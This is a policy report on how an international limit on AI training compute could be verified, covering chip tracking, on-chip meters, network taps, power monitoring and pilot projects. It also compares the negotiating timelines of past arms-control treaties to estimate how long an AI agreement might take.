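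A compute agreement would need similar preparation to follow New START's timetable. Its negotiators would need to know which measurements were technically possible before they promised to make them, and the inspectorate would need equipment that both sides had examined. Monitoring could start before the agreement entered into force. The nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but its preparatory commission already runs most of the planned monitoring stations and shares their data with governments. Inspectors can't demand entry to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

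## How ready the technical means of checking are

If an agreement capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to establish that each side had declared all its AI chips, that those chips had done the work their owners reported, and that no large amount of chip time was missing from the reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. Inspectors could start counting chips at once. Finding out what the chips have computed is much harder, and most of the tools for it are still designs or prototypes.

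### Shavit's three-part design

The best-known early plan comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It has three parts:

1. On each chip, firmware (the chip's built-in software) occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.
2. In the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors and the developer then check together that re-running the transcript would produce the recorded weights.
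3. In the supply chain, chip-producing countries track every chip, so that a buyer can't acquire extra ones and leave them out of the declared total.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million H100s and secretly uses 29,000 of them for 100 days, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A chip picked at random has a 2.9% chance of having been used in the run. If inspectors pick 160 chips at random, the chance that none was used is 0.971^160, or less than 1%. The sample can be this small only if the chips' records are accurate and the country really has a million chips.

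The transcript could also help inspectors enforce other rules, by showing what kind of data a developer used or whether a model exceeded an agreed score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Shavit acknowledged that the design would not cover small training runs or chips already sold without the necessary security features. The design also depends on a reliable way to prove that a transcript is genuine. Ansari reports that existing methods are not yet provably secure and that no system can apply them to the largest training runs at an acceptable cost.

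Later proposals keep Shavit's sampling, re-running and chip tracking. The main change is that several move the record-keeping from the AI chip to separate devices. Engineers could add these devices to existing data centres, and both governments could examine them more easily.

### Counting chips and locating them

The simplest check is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone removing them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could do this immediately. Inspections and cameras show how much hardware a site has, but not what the hardware is doing.

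A server can also check remotely roughly where a chip is. It sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

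This is one of the cheapest methods. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could run the software. The main weakness is that if the owner extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

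### Records kept on the chip

The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. A meter that a rival government could rely on would need stronger protection.

One design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops functioning properly if a new licence does not arrive in time. At 40,000 transistors per block, the blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Nobody has yet manufactured the design or tested it against such attacks.

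Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if someone opens it. The processor monitors the data entering and leaving the chip and can record how much computing the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

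Some leading chips also have "confidential computing", which keeps code and data hidden while letting the chip prove which program it ran. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think governments could introduce checks based on this feature quickly because the hardware is already on sale. Ansari is less optimistic because the research he reviewed suggests the feature does not yet work across many chips at once. It could therefore help check a small test, but not a training run on 29,000 chips.

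### Network monitors and recomputation

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data. A network device called a tap can record fingerprints of this traffic without revealing its contents. The owner declares what job the chips were running and keeps the code and data. Inspectors later choose random pieces of the job, rerun them on a separate cluster and compare the results with the fingerprints. A mismatch suggests the declaration was false.

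Neither government would want to hand its code to the other, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two would build and guard together. It would run the checks automatically and release only the results. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

Inspectors would also have to show that the declared jobs used nearly all the available chip time. A site with 100,000 H100s has 10 million chip-days over 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so inspectors would need to account for at least 71% of the total to rule one out. If a developer could spread a run over ten such sites, inspectors would need to account for 97% at each site. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, they would need to account for 99.7% at a single site.

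Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with these checks. Engineers still need a reliable way to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. They also need tests that detect code and data an owner has designed to pass a partial re-run. The same job can produce slightly different results each time it runs, so inspectors must be able to distinguish normal variation from cheating.

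### Power data and hidden sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, so electricity meters can show whether a site is busy. If a site drew full power while its owner reported that most of the chips were idle, inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

It is harder to tell from power use what a busy site is doing, because climate simulations and other scientific computing can look much like AI training. Ansari describes software that used power and other measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the data centres were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method on owners who disguise their work. Nobody has published false-alarm rates for power data alone, either.

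Meters are useful only once inspectors know where the data centres are. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites and other methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides them. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that investigators could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and one with 100,000 could do so in about 29. Satellites and power data are therefore not enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be harder still to enforce, because a run of that size needs only about 290 H100s, which would fit in three shipping containers, running for 100 days.

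Sales records would narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and investigators could probably trace many of the rest, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. About a million would still be unaccounted for. Whistleblowers, interviews and spying might reveal some of these. Baker and colleagues consider such methods the easiest to start using, but whether they succeed depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

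### How long the missing tools would take

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing limits on AI chips, on a four-point scale from ready to use to speculative. The mechanisms that a multilateral treaty most needs are mostly the least mature. Of the six at the core of such a treaty's checks, governments could already use two, physical inspections and basic controls on chipmaking. The other four still need research: on-chip meters, proof of training, FlexHEG processors and hardware off-switches. A government regulating its own companies is better placed, because it can already use cloud companies' billing records.

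The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Still, Baker and colleagues also conclude that owners will probably be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research advances substantially.

The estimates of how long this will take look contradictory at first.

| Source | What has to happen | Estimated time |
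|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediate |
| Harack and colleagues | Engineers build and install narrow-purpose devices outside the chip | Perhaps only several months |
| Scher and Thiergart | Engineers design and test one FlexHEG version for existing chips | Less than two years |
| Harack and colleagues | Governments become able to verify rules on data-centre computing | A few years, and within five years of serious effort |
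| Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari | Chip companies develop on-chip mechanisms, which then spread widely | 18 months to 4 years, plus 4 years |

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. Building a network tap may take months, but a working system also needs a trusted cluster, methods of analysis, and installation at every large site. Harack and colleagues say that how much this would cost and how long it would take at scale are still unknown. Aarne and colleagues estimate the time until enough chips in use have the new features. If chip companies started in December 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

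Ansari warns that this could be too late. Governments can insist on new chip features because so few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari thinks this leverage might fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. Off-chip devices depend less on that leverage, which is another reason to develop them first.

AI may speed up the software part of these projects. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI would help less with producing chips or persuading a rival government to accept the equipment.

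### Trading access for technology

Governments that wanted an agreement before the technical tools for checking were ready could give inspectors more access instead. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technology.

| Method | What it can show | What the owner must accept | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether they leave | Foreign officials in the building | Ready |
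| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Software that answers outside servers | Near-term |
| On-chip records | How much a chip computes, and possibly which model | Trusted features in the chip | Needs research |
| Taps and recomputation | Whether chips did the declared work | Devices on the network and a trusted cluster | In pilots |
| Power data | Whether a site is busy | Access to meters | Ready for rough checks |

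Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could still answer users' questions, which requires little data to leave a group, but it would struggle to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this arrangement would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to watch the equipment but would not need to see any code.

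Better training methods could weaken this restriction. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (another name for weights) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can match the scale of the largest models.

If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner could switch them off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats shutting down the whole site as the last resort. Checking that chips are off requires almost no new technology, but a shutdown would be very expensive for the owner and would also stop permitted work.

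Methods that rely on new hardware need fewer foreign officials on site, but each government would have to trust equipment that its rival might have supplied. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip can be simpler, so the two countries could make them together in older factories or test them thoroughly.

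Owners also have physical control of the chips and could tamper with them. Ansari thinks a government with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but not thousands of them. The more serious danger is that someone adds a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Because no chip is likely to resist every attack, Ansari recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

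### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are testing parts of this technology. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, describes both projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The system uses a method called DiFR to compare a model's outputs with a second run. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory, which could help show that no undeclared program remains there.

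Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks. It controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which makes this a better test than one the developers ran themselves.

Amodo's account gives no measurements from either project, such as how often the checks catch false declarations or how much they slow down the chips. Both pilots also involve far fewer chips than the 29,000 H100s in the example above. They can show whether the methods work on real hardware, but not yet whether they would work at a large data centre if its government wanted to cheat.

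### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and governance arrangements for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

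The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The website listed 1,171 names at one point, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counted 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google on the first day. That was about 4% of the three workforces, so the statement is better evidence of what senior researchers think than of what most employees do. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

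The US government does not appear to have replied to the statement directly. The day after it was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, Axios reports. In September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down. President Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some guardrails were possible but gave no details. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

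The lack of a clear government position also affects engineers. Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. For instance, a device that shows whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions might not show whether the model had passed a safety test.

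## How long arms-control agreements have taken

Engineers could keep developing monitoring tools while diplomats negotiated, so the talks might be the slower part of reaching an agreement on AI computing. Past arms-control agreements are the best available guide to how long such talks take, but the answer depends on which dates are used. The count can start when a government first proposes an agreement or when formal talks open, and end when negotiators settle the text, governments sign it, it enters into force or the first inspectors arrive.

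For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the answer ranges from 8 years to 35.

| Starting point | Years to an agreed text (September 1992) | Years to the first inspections (June 1997) |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet disarmament plans cover chemical weapons, March 1962 | 30 | 35 |
| The disarmament conference in Geneva puts chemical weapons on its agenda, August 1968 | 24 | 29 |
| Governments sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which commits them to further talks on chemical weapons, April 1972 | 20 | 25 |
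| The Geneva conference sets up a working group, March 1980 | 12 | 17 |
| The United States presents a draft treaty, April 1984 | 8 | 13 |

Most of these dates come from *CWC timeline*, a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Published accounts have counted from nearly all of these starting points. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign, counts 24 years of negotiation in *Chemical weapons*. Walker (2022), a former head of the British Foreign Office's arms-control research unit, counts about 20 in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*. ADST, which collects the recollections of American diplomats, counts nearly 20. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12, and Bennett (2025) counts about eight in *Evolution of Treaties*.

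For a limit on AI computing, the most useful measure is the time from the start of formal talks to the first inspections, because until then neither government can check what the other is doing.

### Twelve agreements compared

Bennett's study, published by the space-policy nonprofit Secure World Foundation, examines ten treaties. The table adds two US-Soviet agreements with extensive inspections: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I).

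| Agreement | First proposed | Formal talks began | Text adopted or signed | In force | First inspections | Years of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | None | 1 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1957 | 1965 | Dec 1966 | Oct 1967 | None | 2 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1972 | 3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1962 | 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | None | 3 |
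| INF Treaty | 1979 | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6 |
| START I | 1981 | June 1982 | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | Mar 1995 | 9 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1962 | Mar 1980 | Sept 1992 | Apr 1997 | June 1997 | 8 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1954 | Jan 1994 | Sept 1996 | Not in force | None | 2 |
| Ottawa Treaty on landmines | 1992 | Oct 1996 | Sept 1997 | Mar 1999 | None | 1 |
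| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Early 2000s | Feb 2007 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | None | 1 |
| New START | Mid-2000s | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | Apr 2011 | 1 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Mid-1990s | July 2010 | Apr 2013 | Dec 2014 | None | 3 |

The last column gives Bennett's rounded figures, except for INF and START I. Two of Bennett's figures are shorter than the dates in the table suggest, because Bennett counts the chemical weapons talks from the American draft of 1984 and the partial test ban talks from 1962, although the test-ban negotiators first met in 1958.

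Bennett's ten figures have a mean of 2.5 years and a median of 2. The NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the comprehensive test ban and New START have dedicated verification systems. Talks for these four treaties lasted 3.5 years on average, compared with 1.8 years for the other six. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without it, the average for treaties with verification systems falls to 2 years.

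The averages also depend on the choice of dates. If the partial test ban is counted as taking five years instead of one, the overall mean rises to 2.9 years and the median to 2.5. Counting the time until entry into force makes a bigger difference. Half of the ten treaties took more than about 20 months to enter into force after the text was agreed, and the comprehensive test ban still hasn't done so. Adding these delays to Bennett's figures raises the median from two years to about four.

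A more serious problem is that Bennett's sample leaves out talks that produced no agreement. Bennett started with 35 treaties and picked ten based on their ratifications, their members' compliance and the harm they had reduced, while trying to include a range of types. This is a sensible way to study how successful treaties come about.

The ten treaties show that governments can sometimes agree quickly, but not how often they do, because the list leaves out attempts that failed. This is called survivorship bias. Nine of the ten negotiations finished within about three years, but that doesn't mean a new one has a 90% chance of doing the same. If another attempt failed for every treaty on the list, only nine out of 20 attempts, or 45%, finished in that time. The average length of the successful talks would be unchanged.

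### The partial test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on ending nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. The talks soon stalled over underground explosions, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the Soviets would accept two or three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

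The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments and given them a reason to show that they could cooperate. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced new talks and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. A treaty was also popular with the public. Gottemoeller, who later negotiated New START for the United States, recalls in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that people were learning that radioactive strontium from the tests was getting into children's milk.

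The three governments' negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July. They agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones and initialled a text ten days later. Their governments signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

In *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, Sokov (2025) concludes that delegations should keep meeting even when they have no prospect of success. The diplomats in Geneva had spent years working through the technical arguments, so their governments could act quickly when the political mood changed.

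But negotiators also finished quickly because they dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. Testing therefore continued underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

Governments could make a similar trade with AI by limiting only the size of data centres. That might be much quicker to negotiate than a limit of 10^26 FLOP on training runs, but it would let developers train any model in their existing data centres.

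### The NPT and its safeguards agreements

Ireland proposed in 1958 that countries agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that serious talks began in 1965.

The first obstacle was West Germany's access to nuclear weapons. The NATO allies were considering a jointly run nuclear force, while the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would keep nuclear weapons out of German hands. In an interview, Lawrence Weiler, one of the American negotiators, described President Johnson's decision to abandon the force as critical (Kimball and Atlas, 2017). He also recalled that an American and a Soviet diplomat took a sailboat out on Lake Geneva one Sunday and solved one of the remaining problems over a picnic. Each told his own government that the solution was the other side's idea, and both governments approved it.

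Countries without nuclear weapons wanted access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Several also refused to permanently give up the option of nuclear weapons. In what Weiler calls the final concession, the negotiators agreed that the treaty would last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it.

Governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, after about three years of formal talks, but left the details of inspection for later. Each member without nuclear weapons had to conclude its own safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members approved a model text only in 1971. The first agreement, with Finland, took effect in February 1972, about a month before the treaty's deadline for its earliest members.

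The hardest case was Western Europe, where an organisation called Euratom already inspected civilian nuclear plants. Euratom's members saw it as a step towards European unity and did not want the IAEA to displace it. Weiler thinks this question took longer to settle than any other. The agreement between Euratom and the IAEA entered into force in February 1977, more than eight and a half years after the NPT was signed. Japan had similar worries about its nuclear industry, and its agreement followed that December.

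The NPT therefore took three years by Bennett's measure, but IAEA inspectors arrived in West Germany under the treaty only about twelve years after talks began. West Germany was the country that had worried the Soviet Union most. The IAEA had existed since 1957, so the negotiators did not have to create an inspectorate as well, which Weiler considers lucky.

Leaving inspections for later let the treaty grow from 46 members at first to 91 by its review conference in 1975. Robichaud finds this encouraging because it suggests that a weak agreement on AI could become stronger. But he says it took three decades, India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme to produce a stronger system. Negotiators who expect AI to advance quickly can't count on having that long.

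### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments first discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1969 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, which governments completed within three years, partly because they left out inspections. Chemical weapons were harder to ban because the superpowers had large stockpiles and many ordinary factories handled chemicals that could also go into weapons. That ban "languished until the 1980s", according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*.

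In 1983 the United States tried to show that inspections could work. It presented a paper on how inspectors could verify the destruction of stockpiles and invited diplomats to a test facility in Utah. Fifty diplomats from 30 countries came, but the Soviet Union and most of its allies declined. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a complete draft treaty in Geneva. The Soviet delegation dismissed it at once, but the draft became the basis of a "rolling text" that negotiators updated as they agreed on each point.

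The breakthrough came in August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections. Former negotiators told Bennett that the American delegation had supported inspections partly because it expected the Soviet Union to reject them. The United States now had to rethink its own position, which slowed the talks.

Even after that concession, the negotiators needed another five years. They spent some of that time testing whether their ideas were practical. In February 1989 the United States carried out a trial inspection at a private chemical plant, and the Soviet Union and other countries later did the same in their own industries. In 1990 the two superpowers signed an agreement to destroy most of their stockpiles. In May 1991 President Bush announced that, once the treaty took effect, the United States would give up its claimed right to retaliate with chemical weapons.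 He also called for a target date for finishing the talks.

In June 1992 Adolf von Wagner, the German diplomat who chaired the negotiations, forced the last decisions by issuing a full text with his own compromises wherever governments still disagreed. The United States accepted it a month later, and the conference adopted a revised version in September.

The treaty was still years from its first inspection when it opened for signature in January 1993. According to the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*, it could not take effect until at least two years after that date and 180 days after the 65th ratification. The two years ended in January 1995, but Hungary did not become the 65th country to ratify until 31 October 1996. The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it.

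The preparatory commission used the delay to build the inspectorate. According to a history by the OPCW (2020), the commission met 16 times in four years, set up a laboratory and equipment store, and settled several verification disputes that the negotiators had left open. In May 1997 the OPCW had 138 inspectors and planned to start routine inspections in June (Leklem, *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*).

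The inspectors were ready before many governments were. Only 31 of the 87 original members submitted their first declarations within the required 30 days, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). By the end of 1997, 73 of 105 members had submitted theirs, and many of the declarations were incomplete. The OPCW still carried out 125 inspections in 22 countries that year. Inspectors spent more than three quarters of their working days in the United States, largely because they were watching it destroy its chemical weapons.

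The convention is the closest precedent for inspecting privately owned data centres, because it also covers a large civilian industry with trade secrets to protect. It took 13 years to get from a full draft to the first inspection, even though the Cold War ended during that time. Bennett's interviewees did not expect anyone to repeat it, and one called the negotiators "extraordinarily lucky in terms of timing".

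### New START

New START is the main example of fast negotiation with strict inspections. The United States and Russia opened talks in May 2009 and signed the treaty in April 2010, after about eight rounds. Inspections began a year later, 23 months after talks opened.

The negotiators missed their deadline, the expiry of START I on 5 December 2009, by four months. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's strategic forces when START I lapsed and did not resume until April 2011, 16 months later.

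New START's negotiators also had an earlier treaty to work from. START I had already defined the weapons, the exchanges of data and the procedures for visiting bases. Both governments employed people who had carried out such inspections, and the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, had worked on START I. The changes her team made were improvements to this existing system. START I had assumed that each missile carried the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests, whereas New START's inspectors checked how many were actually on a missile.

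Building that system under START I took almost 13 years. Formal talks began in June 1982, and the two presidents signed the treaty in July 1991. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had to join the treaty before it could enter into force. Inspections began in March 1995. A first agreement on AI computing would have more in common with START I than with New START.

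### Agreements that failed or never took effect

The first attempt at nuclear arms control lasted about six months. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed international control of nuclear energy, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. The United States would give up its weapons once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. As Gottemoeller recounts, 10 of the 12 governments involved voted for the Baruch Plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan failed.

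Robichaud argues that neither President Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared danger that called for cooperation. More time to negotiate would probably not have led to an agreement. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and a freeze in 1946 would have left it behind the United States. A country trailing in AI might also expect a limit on computing to keep it behind.

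The comprehensive test ban failed at a later stage. Negotiators finished the text in less than three years, but they decided that the treaty would enter into force only when 44 named countries had ratified it. All 44 had nuclear reactors, so the rule ensured that every country capable of building a bomb would be included, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. Thirty years after the treaty's adoption, the United States, China and India are among those that have not ratified it.

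The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any 65 countries had ratified it, so no single government could hold it up. That rule would not suit a limit on AI computing, which would achieve little without the United States and China. An agreement could require ratification by those two, and perhaps by a few chipmaking states, but each country added to that list could also keep the agreement from taking effect.

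Governments agreed to ban biological weapons but then could not agree on how to verify the ban. The 1972 convention had no inspectors. Its members began negotiating a protocol to add them in January 1995, and the chairman had a complete draft by the spring of 2001. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed after six and a half years. Bennett's table lists the Biological Weapons Convention as a three-year negotiation, which is accurate for the ban alone. If inspections are included, the negotiations began in 1969 and are still unfinished.

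The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, but President Carter stopped seeking the Senate's consent after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) notes that START II, signed in 1993, never entered into force either. A proposed treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons has not reached formal negotiations.

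### What speeds talks up or slows them down

Bennett interviewed 21 diplomats, officials and researchers, mostly from Western countries, about what makes arms-control treaties succeed. Their most consistent answer was that the work starts long before formal talks, and Bennett concludes that most agreements are "decades in the making". Government scientists had studied how to verify the chemical weapons and nuclear test bans for many years before serious negotiations were possible, and the results were ready when the politics changed.

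The six verified agreements in the table fit this explanation.

| Agreement | Inspection or monitoring work that negotiators could build on | Years of talks |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Little at first; INF inspections began halfway through | 9 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | National research, but no inspectorate | 8 |
| INF Treaty | Little | 6 |
| NPT | The IAEA, already inspecting some nuclear plants | 3 |
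| Comprehensive test ban | An international group of scientists, working on detection since 1976 | 2 |
| New START | START I's rules and both countries' inspectors | 1 |

Talks lasted six to nine years when the parties had to work out a new kind of inspection, and one to three when they could build on an existing system. Talks on AI computing belong in the first group, because Shavit's design for monitoring training runs dates only from 2023 and there is no inspectorate.

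Politics also explains part of the pattern. The three slowest negotiations all ran through the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers were at their worst in 20 years. The Soviet Union broke off the INF and START talks in late 1983 and returned in 1985. Negotiators then finished the INF Treaty in less than three years.

The number of parties only partly explains how long an agreement takes to negotiate. Bennett finds that small groups can move quickly and that large ones go at the pace of their slowest member. Yet START I took two countries nine years, while more than 100 governments adopted the cluster munitions convention after 15 months. The two superpowers were bargaining over weapons central to their defence plans, whereas most of the governments that banned cluster munitions had few or none to give up.

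Bennett thinks verification makes talks harder to finish because it is complicated, expensive and sensitive for national security. Governments agreed on the partial test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention faster because they left out inspections. The biological weapons protocol shows the risk of leaving inspections out and hoping to add them later. The NPT's members did settle their inspection arrangements later, but the treaty already obliged them to accept inspections, and the agency that would carry them out already existed.

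Crises can help or hurt arms-control talks. The Cuban Missile Crisis helped to produce the partial test ban, and chemical attacks during the Iran-Iraq War added urgency to the talks in Geneva. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the chances of SALT II being ratified, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 the United States stopped arms-control meetings that had shown some promise. Sokov points out that the period just after a serious crisis can be a good time to negotiate, because both sides want to steady the relationship. A crisis between the United States and China caused by AI might have that effect, but one over Taiwan could just as easily end the talks.

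Sokov and Bennett agree that rivals can make a deal without trusting each other, but the rivals do have to meet. Sokov calculates that the superpowers were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, whereas the United States and Russia negotiated for only about five years between 1992 and 2025. By negotiation he means delegations that meet every day for weeks or months, with time to ask questions and probe the answers. He doesn't count twice-yearly meetings of a day or two at which officials read out statements. The dialogue that the United States and China are developing on AI would have to become much more intensive to meet his definition.

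Bennett also finds that shorter negotiations are more likely to succeed, because less can go wrong. Governments change, diplomats move on, and their replacements may not know why their country objected to a clause. Talks that last more than four years will span an American presidential election. But some of the correlation probably arises because governments that already agree on most things finish sooner and are more likely to succeed.

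A deadline can help governments that want an agreement. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa to sign a landmine ban by the end of the following year, and 122 did. NPT members set 1996 as the target for the comprehensive test ban, and negotiators met it. New START's negotiators missed their deadline even though both presidents wanted the treaty. A deadline could not have saved the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union opposed it.

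Letting a majority adopt a treaty, rather than requiring consensus, can save years. Any member of the Geneva disarmament conference can block a decision, and Bennett's interviewees blame this rule for some 30 years of deadlock there. When India blocked the comprehensive test ban in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote within a week.

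After talks on cluster munitions that required consensus had failed to produce a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007 to start a separate negotiation, known as the Oslo process. The rules for the final conference in Dublin allowed a two-thirds vote if governments could not agree. They never needed to vote, but the rule meant that no single government could block an agreement. The landmine talks had used the same rule ten years earlier.

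The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Majority voting lets willing governments complete a treaty without the others, which works when the aim is to stigmatise a weapon and bring in more countries over time. Without the United States and China, 100 governments could vote through a treaty limiting training runs to 10^26 FLOP in little more than a year, but nearly all the runs above that limit would continue.

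## Estimating the time for an agreement on AI computing

Nobody has negotiated a limit on AI training runs, so any estimate of how long that would take combines the record of older agreements with a good deal of judgement. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made a detailed estimate in 2023. He imagined an agreement between the United States and China that would forbid training runs likely to produce powerful AI outside human control. The size of a run would be one warning sign. Features on the chips, on-site inspections and new institutions would verify compliance, and members might refuse to export AI chips to countries that didn't join.

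Guest estimated that, if the talks succeeded, the two governments would sign an agreement about four years after becoming seriously alarmed about AI, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

### Five groups of past agreements

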